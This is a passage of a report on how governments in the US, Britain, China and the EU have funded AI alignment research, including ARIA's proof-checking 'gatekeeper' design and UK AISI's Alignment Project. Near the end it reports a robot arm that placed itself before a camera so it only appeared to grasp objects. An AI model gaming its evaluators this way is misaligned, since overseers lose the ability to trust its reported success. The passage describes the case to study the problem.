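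The methods NSF asked for also suited the problem. NSF argued that a fixed set of test cases gives little assurance about how a system will behave in new conditions. It asked for tests in realistic but pessimistic environments, monitoring during use, and in some cases ways to inspect a model's internal logic and find behavior that ordinary testing would miss. A team using these methods would have had a fair chance of catching the agent that ran past the coin. NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers and projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate.

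Each team had to state exactly what safety meant for its system and then show that the system met that standard. This helps with goal misgeneralization, because testers can compare the system's behavior with the standard. It helps less with goal misspecification, because the standard can leave something out, as the rules for bladder infections left out methotrexate.

NSF spent $10.9 million on its first 11 projects. Two clearly concerned intended behavior. Harvard researchers proposed theoretical assurances that generative AI would not stray from what its developers intended, and a team from UCLA and Illinois listed aligning AI with human values among its aims. Most of the others dealt with machines in unfamiliar conditions, with projects such as stress tests for self-driving software, monitors for robots and safer control of power grids. NSF capped awards at $1.5 million, so the two projects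 on intended behavior received at most $3 million combined.

Part of the program's money was private. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it, a quarter of the planned $20 million if that total includes the grant. Open Philanthropy's staff could not take part in any proposal. They could observe the review process and read anonymous reviews, but NSF chose the winners. Open Philanthropy had been funding technical safety research since at least 2015, so it probably influenced the choice of subject. It is unclear whether NSF would have run the program without the grant.

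### Britain

The British government promised in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Two programs later funded related research.

The earlier one is Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, a state research agency that resembles DARPA. ARIA (2024) opened it with a £3.5 million call, and the whole program now has £59 million. The original plan was to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world:

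1. People, with AI's help, build a mathematical model of whatever the system will affect, such as an electricity grid.
2. They write a specification, for instance an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.
3. The AI proposes a way to run the grid, together with a proof that it meets the specification in the model.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the proposal goes no further.

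The checker blocks harmful proposals even from an AI with the wrong goal, provided that the model is accurate and the specification covers the harm, so nobody needs to know what the AI is pursuing. The difficulty is then in writing the specification, which can still misstate the intended goal. *Safeguarded AI*, by Ammann, ARIA's current director for the program, treats this as a serious problem. The program includes work on helping people put their goals into words, exposing hidden assumptions in a specification, and deciding whose preferences it should reflect. In the terms Russell and colleagues used, this is research on validity as well as verification.

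ARIA then changed direction twice. David Dalrymple, the first director, had set aside £18 million for a team to train specialized AI to use the program's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the same abilities anyway, and that he would more likely than not have chosen no team. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money into the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

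Ammann gave two reasons in May 2026: AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by using AI to produce software that comes with a proof of correctness. It is due to finish at the end of 2027. On its *Funded projects* page, ARIA has moved the program from "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

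The new version is further from alignment but still related to it. Dalrymple pointed out that a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A model that writes code can't pass by handling only the cases it expects to be tested, but it can still exploit a gap in the specification. Ammann concedes that the benefit of using AI in this work depends partly on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

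Britain's second program, the Alignment Project, is much easier to classify. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limited it to two challenges: preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and designing systems that don't try. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That averages about £450,000 per project.

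One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its system has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should make hidden aims less likely. Another grant supports economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules, incentives and control over an AI system's memory could shape its behavior.

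The £27 million combines public funding with money from companies and several philanthropies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contributed. Other governments joined the project too. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that Canada's AI safety institute was funding four researchers as part of it.

The UK government's motives were partly economic, as they had been for the Alvey Programme. At the launch, it described lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and argued that solving alignment would help Britain keep its competitive edge.

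The fund's future is less clear. UK AISI first announced that applications would reopen in summer 2026. Its *The Alignment Project* page now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. That sum covers testing, research and technical standards, but the Treasury did not set aside a share for alignment.

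### China

China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The Council wanted AI to develop in a safe, reliable and controllable way, and it called for tests of AI systems' complexity, risk, uncertainty, explainability and potential economic impact. The American plan of 2016 includes all of these among its metrics, so the Chinese drafters had very probably read it. But they included no clear counterpart to the American warning that a programmed goal may differ from the intended one.

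Chinese funding is hard to classify, partly because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. A grant for AI *anquan* may pay for research on alignment, hacking or keeping forbidden content out of a chatbot's answers. In the early 2020s, the National Natural Science Foundation of China started a large program on explainable and general-purpose AI methods that has more in common with DARPA's XAI than with alignment research.

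In late 2023, the same foundation issued what seems to be the first national call for proposals to mention alignment. It covered about half a dozen topics in generative AI, one of which was aligning large models with human values and safety requirements. Each grant was worth about 500,000 yuan, or $70,000, which might pay for a few graduate students for a year. These grants were only part of China's effort, because state-backed institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory also employ safety researchers and don't need a grant competition to pay them.

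### The European Union

European funders have mostly used the term "trustworthy AI". An expert group appointed by the European Commission defined it in 2019 through seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and fairness. In 2020 the Commission put €50 million into four research networks. One of them, TAILOR, worked on the foundations of trustworthy AI by combining machine learning with explicit reasoning.

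Research under this heading, particularly on human oversight, can help with alignment. But a system could satisfy most of the seven requirements while pursuing the wrong goal. A hiring program might protect applicants' data, treat groups equally and explain each decision, yet select people who interview well when the employer wanted people who would do the job well.

An introductory passage in the EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions possible problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent", but the Act is a law, not a research plan. In 2025 the Commission's AI Office offered about €9 million for technical help in assessing dangers from general-purpose models, including loss of control. The money was for a regulator's tests, not for research on how to align a model. The EU does fund some alignment research, such as AlignAI, a doctoral network on language models and human values. But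 researchers chose that subject themselves in an open competition, so it counts as general science funding rather than a state AI program.

### The four records compared

| | Alignment first named by the state | First dedicated call | Size | What it paid for | Earliest program on a broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2016, in a research plan | 2023, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Safety guarantees, monitoring and stress tests for learning systems | 2017, XAI |
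| Britain | 2021, in a national strategy | 2025, the Alignment Project | £15 million, later £27 million | 60 projects on alignment and control | 2020, a £33 million program on trustworthy autonomous systems |
| China | 2023, in a funding call | 2023, one topic in a call on generative AI | About $70,000 a grant | Values and safety of large models | Early 2020s, explainable AI |
| European Union | 2024, in a law | None clear | None | None | 2020, networks on trustworthy AI |

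The last column includes research on explanation, robustness and trustworthiness, which makes DARPA the earliest funder of alignment research in the group. If only work on wrong goals and the control of misaligned systems counts, NSF is the earliest, and DARPA's first qualifying program is AI Forge in 2026.

### A grant that fits both definitions

Counting grants can't settle this question, as one award from the Alignment Project shows. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's values during training. Many networks can fit the same training data, and it is hard to predict which one today's optimizers will produce. Silverstein helped develop an optimizer called Energy Conserving Descent, which should arrive at different solutions with known probabilities.

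There is a good case for counting this as alignment research, because the optimizer is part of the inductive bias that determines which goal a model learns when training rewards several goals equally. Suppose developers knew that their optimizer would produce the intended goal 30% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time. If they trained five models independently, the chance that at least one had the intended goal would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. They would still have to work out which model it was, but they would know the search was worthwhile. They could also change the optimizer to improve the odds. UK AISI expects the project to examine whether training can be steered toward "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones".

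There is also a good case against counting the grant as alignment research. The project will test whether a change to the network's design speeds up training and improves performance, which any AI company would want for commercial reasons. If the design change works but the steering doesn't, the grant will produce a better way to train all models, including misaligned ones. Under NSF's rules, a proposal that improved safety mainly through better performance would have been out of scope.

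The grant counts as alignment research if classified by its purpose, but it has no results to judge yet. The stated purpose of NSF's power-grid project is reliability, but its results could still be relevant to alignment, because a method for finding out how a learned controller behaves in rare events could also expose a wrongly learned goal.

Government spending totals for alignment research depend heavily on how the term is defined, so comparisons between governments mean very little without a stated definition. NSF's first awards come to $10.9 million on a broad count and at most $3 million on a narrow one. Britain's two programs come to £86 million with Safeguarded AI and £27 million without it. The EU's total falls from at least €50 million to almost nothing on the narrow count.

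### How large were the sums?

These are the main figures for comparison. OpenAI's gift of $7.5 million, or £5.6 million, implies a rate of about $1.34 to the pound.

| Funding | Period | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian AI research | Budget year 2023 | $1.8 billion | All federal AI research and development outside defense |
| EU AI investment | 2021–2027 | €1 billion a year | The Commission's target for its research and digital programs |
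| Chinese public AI research | 2018 | $2 billion to $8.4 billion | An outside estimate, military research included |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023–2024 | $20 million | Planned grants, apparently including a $5 million gift |
| The Alignment Project | 2025–2026 | £27 million ($36 million) | Grants paid for by governments, companies and philanthropies |
| Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $12 million | Technical alignment and oversight projects |
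| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | 2026 | $160 million | One organization, with $52 million of it conditional |

The American total comes from Stanford University's AI Index, and the Chinese estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. NSF's $10 million a year was a little over 0.5% of the American total, even if every project counts as alignment research. If only the two clear cases count, the share was less than 0.2%. The total is broad, since it includes applied work in medicine, farming and weather forecasting, but alignment was a tiny part of public AI research on any reasonable count.

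For a short time, government funding compared well with private donations. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year, so the British fund was larger from the start. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives a much higher figure for the same funder in 2021, $81.7 million. The two figures probably count different things, since "technical safety" is a broader category than alignment and oversight.

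In 2026, Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, approved $160 million for a new research organization, Resolution. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this its largest AI safety grant. The guaranteed part alone, $108 million, is three times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. A private donor was thus funding alignment research on a much larger scale than the British government, which had helped build expertise in the subject.

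Private money on this scale may not be dependable. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two companies going public. If so, the budget for checking AI companies' work would rise and fall with those companies' share prices. Government funding is vulnerable in a different way, because an agency can redirect or close a program within months, as both British programs illustrate.

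The laboratories very probably spend the most, but they don't publish a figure for alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the money as putting rigorous alignment research on a "(closer to) even footing" with the leading laboratories, which suggests that even $160 million falls short of what they spend. A hypothetical laboratory with 100 alignment researchers, each costing $1 million a year in salary and computing, would spend ten times as much each year as NSF's program did. Its spending might also be harder to classify than any grant, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both better aligned and easier to sell.

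Some of this money belongs to more than one category. OpenAI's $7.5 million is both laboratory spending and part of a British state program. Open Philanthropy's gift to NSF is philanthropy that reached researchers as federal grants. Adding laboratory, philanthropic and government funding together counts these sums twice unless the overlap is subtracted.

### Did the three waves delay funding?

The United States named the alignment problem before Britain, China or the EU did, in a plan that used DARPA's three waves, and was also the first to open a dedicated funding call. The other three did not organize their AI funding around the waves, so they should have acted before the US if the scheme had kept governments from seeing the problem.

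The comparison within the United States suggests the opposite. NSF, which did not mention the waves in its call, funded work on unintended objectives three years before DARPA, which had popularized the waves. But other differences between the agencies could explain the gap on their own. NSF supports basic research in universities, while DARPA looks for military uses, and NSF had a philanthropic partner that already cared about the subject.

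The spread of capable language models explains most of the dates better. China's call and the Alignment Project both came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, once officials were using such systems and reading about their failures. NSF's call appeared only three months after ChatGPT, and an agency usually needs longer than that to agree on a program with outside partners and draft the rules. Open Philanthropy's interest is therefore a more likely cause of NSF's call than ChatGPT or the absence of the three waves.

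## Did funders' categories change what researchers studied?

DARPA's three waves probably drew very little attention away from alignment. The agency's programs changed how contractors tested their work and what they called it, and they brought together people with related interests. But few researchers worked on alignment in 2016, and most of them had other sources of money. Companies also influenced the field much more than any state program did. DARPA may have made more difference by leaving alignment out, since its managers had a good record of turning a few scattered projects into a research community and could have tried to do the same for alignment.

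### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) provides the best measurement of how much money changes what researchers study, using data on medical research from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH funds many projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues calls on set topics, partly to fill gaps where it has no active grants. Myers estimated how scientists weighed the money in these calls against how far the topics were from their earlier work.

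Changing scientists' direction was expensive. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the abstract of an earlier version, which reported that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. Similarity to past work mattered far more than the size of the budget. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity to a call was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

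At the planned rates, the eleven teams in DARPA's XAI program would have cost between $9 million and $22 million a year. At the NIH price, if DARPA had spent all of that money on persuading scientists to change subjects, it would have moved roughly 9 to 22 of them by that small distance. The price may well be lower in computer science, where a new subject seldom requires a new laboratory. But even at a fifth of the price, XAI would have moved only about 100 people slightly, so it very probably relied on researchers who were already close to the subject.

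NSF's first safety grants averaged about $1 million per project. Most went to research on how machines behave in unfamiliar conditions, a related subject with many more researchers than alignment had.

Calls on set topics seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost, so Myers's results don't mean that such calls waste money. Myers studied people with established research records. A program could have a larger effect on doctoral students, who have less past work to abandon.

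### Solicitations follow researchers too

Researchers influence what goes into solicitations, which look like a funder's most direct means of control. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* quotes a startup founder who told Fuchs that DARPA managers became excited about the company's project and "got a program out of this".

Widder and colleagues found a similar pattern in defense agencies' calls for proposals. They used software to group calls that agencies reissue under nearly the same title, then followed three series of basic-research calls. In one series, control theory was prominent in the late 2000s and gave way to big data and network science around 2012. Techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became popular among academics. In successive revisions of a 2013 social science call, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm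 then in fashion.

The "one small problem" pattern, in which a funder praises a method and then names where it falls short, helps explain how funders influenced research. In a 2021 call, the funder praised reinforcement learning for its "dramatic success" at games such as Go, but doubted that it would work on "problems of practical interest". Researchers had already developed the method, and the funder added the military setting where it still fell short. Such a call pushes researchers to find a new application for what they already do, which is a much smaller change than reconsidering what the system is for.

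Deep learning is a good test of how much solicitations influence research. In 2017 and 2018, defense funders complained in their calls about its "crippling fragility", and several calls prohibited it. Researchers adopted it anyway, and from about 2020 funders treated it as inevitable in their calls. This is fairly strong evidence that these funders could not stop researchers from adopting a technique that worked, though other parts of the defense department were funding deep learning at the same time, including through XAI. Widder and colleagues read only the calls, not the contracts that followed, so they can't show how many researchers complied.

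### Milestones decide what counts as success

Once a team has a contract, its milestones restrict its work more than the original topic did. Under Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, teams had to pass "go/no-go" reviews, typically after six to nine months. Fuchs describes a program on using light to carry signals within computer chips. Teams had nine months to build and demonstrate working devices, then two years to design and validate networks of them, with a measurable milestone every six months. Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money that went to university researchers fell by nearly half.

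A schedule of milestones and go/no-go reviews favors problems that already have a way to measure progress. In 2016, alignment researchers had no standard test for whether a system had learned the wrong goal. Five years later, Langosco and colleagues tested for this by moving the coin that an agent had been trained to reach in the game CoinRun. A program manager could have made inventing such a test the first milestone, but a team that had only a clearer definition of the problem after a year would have struggled at a go/no-go review.

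Milestones can also improve research. XAI's measures led its teams to run large user studies, the program's clearest effect on how researchers worked. A measure that rewarded finding a hidden wrong goal might have had as much influence.

There is some evidence of this effect across a whole field. Widder and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it their own, which found that the course and culture of natural language processing changed when the defense department moved from "patient" funding to benchmarks, standard tests on which teams compete for the best score.

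### Program managers build communities

Fuchs interviewed more than fifty people about four chip technologies that DARPA supported between 1992 and 2008, including the agency's managers, company engineers and professors. The managers did much more than hand out money:

1. They asked military officers what they needed, and leading scientists what might be possible.
2. They gave small grants to separate groups working on a common theme.
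3. They made those groups present their results to one another at workshops.
4. They used DARPA's reputation to persuade companies and other agencies to invest.

One manager described how a program on mixing germanium into silicon began. A scientist had two measurements showing how the mixture changed an electrical property. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third, which arrived by fax the next day. The manager gave the scientist a small grant, then called IBM and learned that its researchers were looking at the same effect. The manager gave them about $2 million, and IBM later invested its own money.

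A community like this needs some ideas to start from. Another manager told Fuchs that it would have been impossible to sell a program without three or four promising approaches from researchers. By the summer of 2016, alignment researchers had that many. The Future of Humanity Institute had just given the White House four topics it called "shovel ready", and groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Google and OpenAI were working on related problems. A DARPA manager could have funded several of these groups and brought them together.

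Whether funders' categories changed what researchers studied depends on what the funders would have done otherwise. If DARPA had never described AI in waves, the same managers would probably have funded much the same research under another name. But the subject of alignment might have gained university researchers years earlier if one manager had started a program on it in 2016.

Fuchs's evidence has no comparison group of similar technologies without a program manager, which is an important weakness. All four technologies had DARPA's support and seemed critical to the future of computing, so they might have succeeded without it. Nobody has a good solution to this problem. Fuchs (2019), in slides on agencies modeled on DARPA, calls large-scale causal evaluation "elusive", partly because one rare success can justify many failures and may take longer to appear than politicians can wait.

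### Old work under new names

Researchers can also respond to a funder's category by describing existing work differently, and some calls come close to inviting this. In *Critical Orientation of Mathematics to Produce Advancements in Science and Security (COMPASS)*, DARPA asks mathematicians to find a new connection between a mathematical framework and a defense application, and then formulate a defense problem within that framework. A mathematician who has spent ten years on one framework can comply by looking for a military problem that suits it.

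Relabeling makes a funder's influence look larger than it is. Suppose 50 groups study how to make neural networks easier to understand, and 10 of them call this "explainable AI". After a program with that name begins, another 30 adopt the phrase. A count of titles and abstracts would show the subject growing from 10 groups to 40, although none of them had changed what they studied.

Alignment research can also be funded under another name. Shah and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as a subproblem of robustness, so a researcher could study it under a robustness grant without using the word "alignment". Someone searching for alignment grants would then miss the research, while someone searching for robustness grants would overestimate the funder's foresight.

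### The pull of industry

Companies had far more money to offer researchers than governments did. In 2021, US government agencies outside defense allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Industry's figure almost certainly covers much more than research, but in 2019 Google's parent company spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as all those agencies allocated two years later. By 2023 the agencies' total had grown only to $1.8 billion.

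| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New North American AI PhDs who went to industry | 21% in 2004 | Almost 70% in 2020 |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
| Benchmarks on which industry, alone or with universities, had the best model | 62% before 2017 | 91% from 2020 |

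*Who is leading in AI* (2023) reports that papers with company involvement also receive about twice as many citations as others. Companies have a great deal of talent and computing power, which may explain some of the difference.

Company researchers tended to specialize in deep learning with large amounts of data and computing, and most of the field followed their lead rather than DARPA's call for a third wave of AI. By 2026 the companies' influence had reached DARPA's own solicitations. In one on the mathematics of cooperating AI agents, DARPA cites Anthropic's announcement of a new model to support a statement about how well agents write code.

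### Who paid for the early alignment papers?

If government programs had directly shaped alignment research, its early papers should credit them. In a reasonable sample of five well-known papers from 2016 to 2022, one has a clear connection to DARPA.

That paper is *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. In its main example, the person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

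Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, and making one of each is worth 1. But if the robot sees two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should give up 0.02 at first to gain 4.1 later. More generally, making two staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so a person who prefers staples should still make one of each whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. People teach a robot best by choosing informative examples, which aren't always the ones they would choose for themselves.

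The paper ends by returning to Norbert Wiener's warning about the purpose we put into a machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose building machines that provably arrive at the right purpose as they learn, rather than giving them a fixed one. DARPA helped fund this work, which directly addresses goal misspecification.

But DARPA doesn't seem to have asked for it, or to have foreseen that its funding would contribute to alignment. The agency's support came through a contract from its Defense Sciences Office and a program called SIMPLEX. DARPA's *SIMPLEX* page describes a search for mathematical frameworks and tools for analyzing scientific data, which might help people discover new materials or drugs. The page's summary doesn't mention machines learning what people want.

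*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, has no such connection. They thank OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting the research and don't mention a government. In their experiments, people watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The system learned a reward from these choices and trained on it. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips, though nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. Developers later used this approach to train language models to follow instructions.

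The ideas behind the goal misgeneralization research came from researchers, not from a funder's call, and their origins are unusually well documented. Two members of Langosco and colleagues' team independently proposed demonstrating the failure, a third suggested using CoinRun, and Rohin Shah proposed the name.

| Paper | Government support credited | Other support credited |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | DARPA; an NSF fellowship for one co-author | Future of Life Institute and two Berkeley research centers |
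| Concrete Problems in AI Safety | None | Google Brain; Future of Life Institute and OpenAI, for one co-author |
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* | None | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Langosco and colleagues | German Research Foundation, for one co-author | AI Safety Camp, Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund |
| Shah and colleagues | None | None named; the researchers worked at DeepMind |

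Two of the five papers credit a government, and only one credits DARPA. This supports the view that state programs made little difference, but the result depends heavily on which papers are in the sample. Three related papers from universities all credit governments:

- *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which treats a written reward as a clue to what its designer meant, had support from the US Air Force's research office and an NSF fellowship, as well as from private donors.
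- *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which makes the paperclip game's calculations faster, had support from NSF's robotics program and Open Philanthropy.
- *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had support from a British government-funded center for doctoral students.

Adding them raises the share from two in five to five in eight. Whether a paper had government money depended more on where its researchers worked than on its subject, because university researchers applied for public grants and fellowships and laboratory researchers didn't need to.

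An acknowledgment proves that money reached somebody who worked on the paper, but not that the funder wanted the result or that the research would have stopped without the money. Russell had been publishing on how to infer rewards from behavior since 1998, so the work on cooperative learning would very likely have gone ahead on private grants. In Widder and colleagues' critique of military funding, one of the three co-authors, Sireesh Gururaja, thanks the military for partly supporting his work, though not that project. This doesn't mean that the Pentagon commissioned the critique.

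A missing acknowledgment proves even less, because researchers thank the people who funded the paper, not those who funded the earlier research behind it or their own training. Christiano and colleagues cite more than a decade of university work on learning from human feedback, so ruling out government influence would also require tracing who funded that work.

Abbeel and Dragan's work is better evidence than any single acknowledgment, because both co-wrote the 2016 paper on cooperative learning and then served on Berkeley's XAI team. If DARPA's categories drew researchers away from alignment, these two should have been among the first to leave. But both co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design* in the program's first year, and both brought their interest in goals into research on explanation by working with Huang and colleagues on a way for robots to teach people their reward functions. Two people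 are still a very small sample.

### Did DARPA's solicitation create the boom in explainability?

Publications on explainable AI increased rapidly after DARPA's solicitation of August 2016, but the raw count can't show that DARPA caused the increase, because machine learning as a whole was also growing quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers on explainability rose from 100 to 800 a year while all machine learning papers rose from 10,000 to 40,000. Explainability's share of the field would have doubled, from 1% to 2%, and the rest of the increase would reflect the field's fourfold growth. Only the doubling would need a separate explanation, and some of it would come from researchers relabeling their work. The phrase "explainable AI" was hardly established before DARPA used it, so counting papers that use the phrase would overstate DARPA's influence.

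There were other causes in the same months. In April 2016 the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. The regulation requires organizations that make certain fully automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagree about whether this gives people a right to an explanation of each decision, but the dispute gave researchers a reason to work on explaining automated decisions.

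Researchers were also already interested in explaining AI systems. In February 2016, a group at the University of Washington released LIME, an example of what DARPA would later call model induction. That June, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed transparency among the subjects other researchers were pursuing. Neural networks had become accurate enough to use but were still very hard to understand, so someone was going to work on explaining them.

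If the law was the main cause, growth should have been strongest in Europe and in fields such as lending and hiring. If DARPA was the main cause, growth should have been strongest among American teams and in experiments with users. The most convincing test would compare the teams DARPA funded with the applicants it narrowly rejected, but the agency doesn't publish rejected proposals.

DARPA's XAI program most likely gave explainable AI its common name and sped up its growth, especially in user studies, but did not create the field. This weakens the argument that the program steered researchers toward the wrong remedy, because European law and the opacity of neural networks would have drawn people to explanation anyway. Neither gave them any particular reason to ask whether a system had the wrong goal.

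### Should alignment researchers take state money?

Some people in the alignment community thought that NSF's involvement might do more harm than good. They gave several reasons:

- The field already had a lot of money, so even a substantial contribution from NSF would add little.
- Researchers who had accepted government grants regretted it, because the grants distorted their work.
- Government funders had derailed other fields, nanotechnology among them.
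- NSF's involvement would attract hostile or distracting people.
- Prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI might make governments more eager to race for it.

The first reason depends on what counts as alignment funding. NSF planned to spend $10 million a year. That was 12% of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety in 2021, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, but 83% of what Open Philanthropy spent on alignment and oversight in 2024, according to Transformer's narrower count. By the narrower count, NSF's contribution was large if the money went to alignment.

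The worry about distortion has some force under that condition. The reports of regret came from private conversations, so outsiders can't check them or know how many satisfied researchers were never asked. But Myers's results give a separate reason to expect that a funding call on a small subject will draw mostly researchers from larger, related subjects, and NSF's first awards did go mostly to such researchers. The same may have happened in nanotechnology. The word once referred mainly to machines that would build things atom by atom. After the US government began a large national initiative in 2000, much of the money went to chemistry and materials science under the same name. People still dispute whether this derailed the field or rescued it from an impractical idea.

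The Berkeley papers are the best evidence against the concern that funders' categories changed what researchers studied. The Berkeley researchers took money from DARPA, the Air Force and NSF and still produced some of the most direct early research on wrongly specified goals. But much of that money came through fellowships and contracts under broad programs, which left them free to choose the question. A contract with fixed measures and a review every nine months might have steered them toward other questions.

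The fear of a race is harder to assess, and even people who raised it were unsure. But China had been openly aiming for world leadership in AI for more than five years when NSF issued its call, so governments hardly needed safety research to learn that AI was important.

Other researchers wanted the state involved. Ian Goodfellow told the White House in 2016 that public funding would help researchers deal with problems early. Open Philanthropy gave its $5 million to NSF and let the agency choose the researchers, though it could have chosen them itself. Researchers who refuse state money are also still subject to funders' influence, because they depend more on a few donors and on the companies whose systems they study.

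Widder and colleagues object on moral grounds to military funding in particular. They argue that the label "basic research" lets academics avoid thinking about how the military will use their results. One Army call for research on laser sensing, for example, mentions that the work could support artillery targeting. Alignment researchers can't easily answer this objection by pointing to the purpose of their work, because a method that makes a machine pursue its operator's goals more faithfully would also work in a weapon.

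## Does research on military reliability also serve alignment?

Research on military reliability serves alignment if it could show that a system is pursuing the wrong goal. Most earlier defense programs took the goal as given. In its June 2026 plans for AI Forge, a joint program with NSF, DARPA asked for research that didn't, and named goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as causes of AI failure. DARPA was catching up with alignment research, with help from AI companies. A national plan had named misspecification almost ten years earlier, and Langosco and colleagues had demonstrated misgeneralization about five years earlier.

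### The argument that reliability is alignment

A defense funder could argue as follows:

1. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its operators intend.
2. A military system is reliable if it keeps doing what its operators intend in unfamiliar conditions and under attack.
3. Research that extends the conditions in which a system does what its operators intend therefore makes it better aligned.
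4. Defense agencies have funded such research for years, so they have funded alignment research.

The first premise is a common definition. CNAS uses it but notes that some people also count a system's wider effects on society. DARPA similarly defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent".

The third premise also has some support. War is full of friction, deception and rapid change, so it is more likely to reveal that a system has learned a wrong goal that matched the right one in training. An enemy also has a strong incentive to look for situations in which a system misbehaves, as alignment testers do. CNAS adds that a model compromised by an attacker may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools can detect both.

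The second premise is harder to accept. Testers measure reliability against a written requirement, and a system can meet a faulty requirement every time, even in combat. So the argument holds only for research that also tests whether the requirement is right or checks what goal the system is pursuing.

### How a wrong goal differs from a fault

Military testing grew out of accidents in which the system had the right goal. In 2003, for example, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. CNAS thinks the testing that followed such accidents has worked reasonably well for conventional software, because engineers can trace its rules. It works less well for neural networks. A wrong goal adds further difficulties, because tests can fail to reveal it, the errors it causes tend to add up, and the problem grows worse as the system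 becomes more capable.

To illustrate the first difficulty, CNAS describes a robot arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, using ratings from people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A reliability test using the same camera would have passed the arm every time.

In an invented example, two programs schedule fuel deliveries to a base. The first makes random errors of about 10 tons a day, sometimes too much and sometimes too little. The second has learned to save on transport by sending 2 tons too little every day. After 100 days, the first program's errors have mostly cancelled out, leaving a total error of typically about √100 × 10 = 100 tons, while the second program is 100 × 2 = 200 tons short. A tester who scored each day's delivery separately would have found the second program's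 errors five times smaller.

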